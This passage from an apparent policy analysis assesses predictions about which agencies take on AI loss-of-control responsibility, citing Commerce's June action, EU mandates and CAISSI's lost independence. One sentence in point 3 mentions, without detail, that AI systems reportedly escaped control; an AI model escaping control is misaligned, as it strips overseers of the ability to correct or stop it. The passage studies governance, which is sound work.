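3. Whether claims follow alarming incidents and rivals' moves is undecided. Commerce's action in June fits the prediction very well, but alarms were too common in 2026 for its timing to prove much. The lack of any American claim after AI systems reportedly escaped control is evidence on the other side.

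4. The prediction that loss of control would reach agencies only by order or statute is borne out so far, mainly by the EU. No official is known to have campaigned for responsibility for it. In the United States it has not reached any agency, and private lobbying could still come to light.

5. It is undecided whether bodies without strong reputations and varied supporters lose their tasks or independence for that reason. CAISSI lost much of its independence, but it had more support than the prediction assumes, and the same administration also purged the leadership of the far better-known NSA. If the new Congress passes Obernolte's bill and the center starts publishing again, its supporters will have mattered after all.
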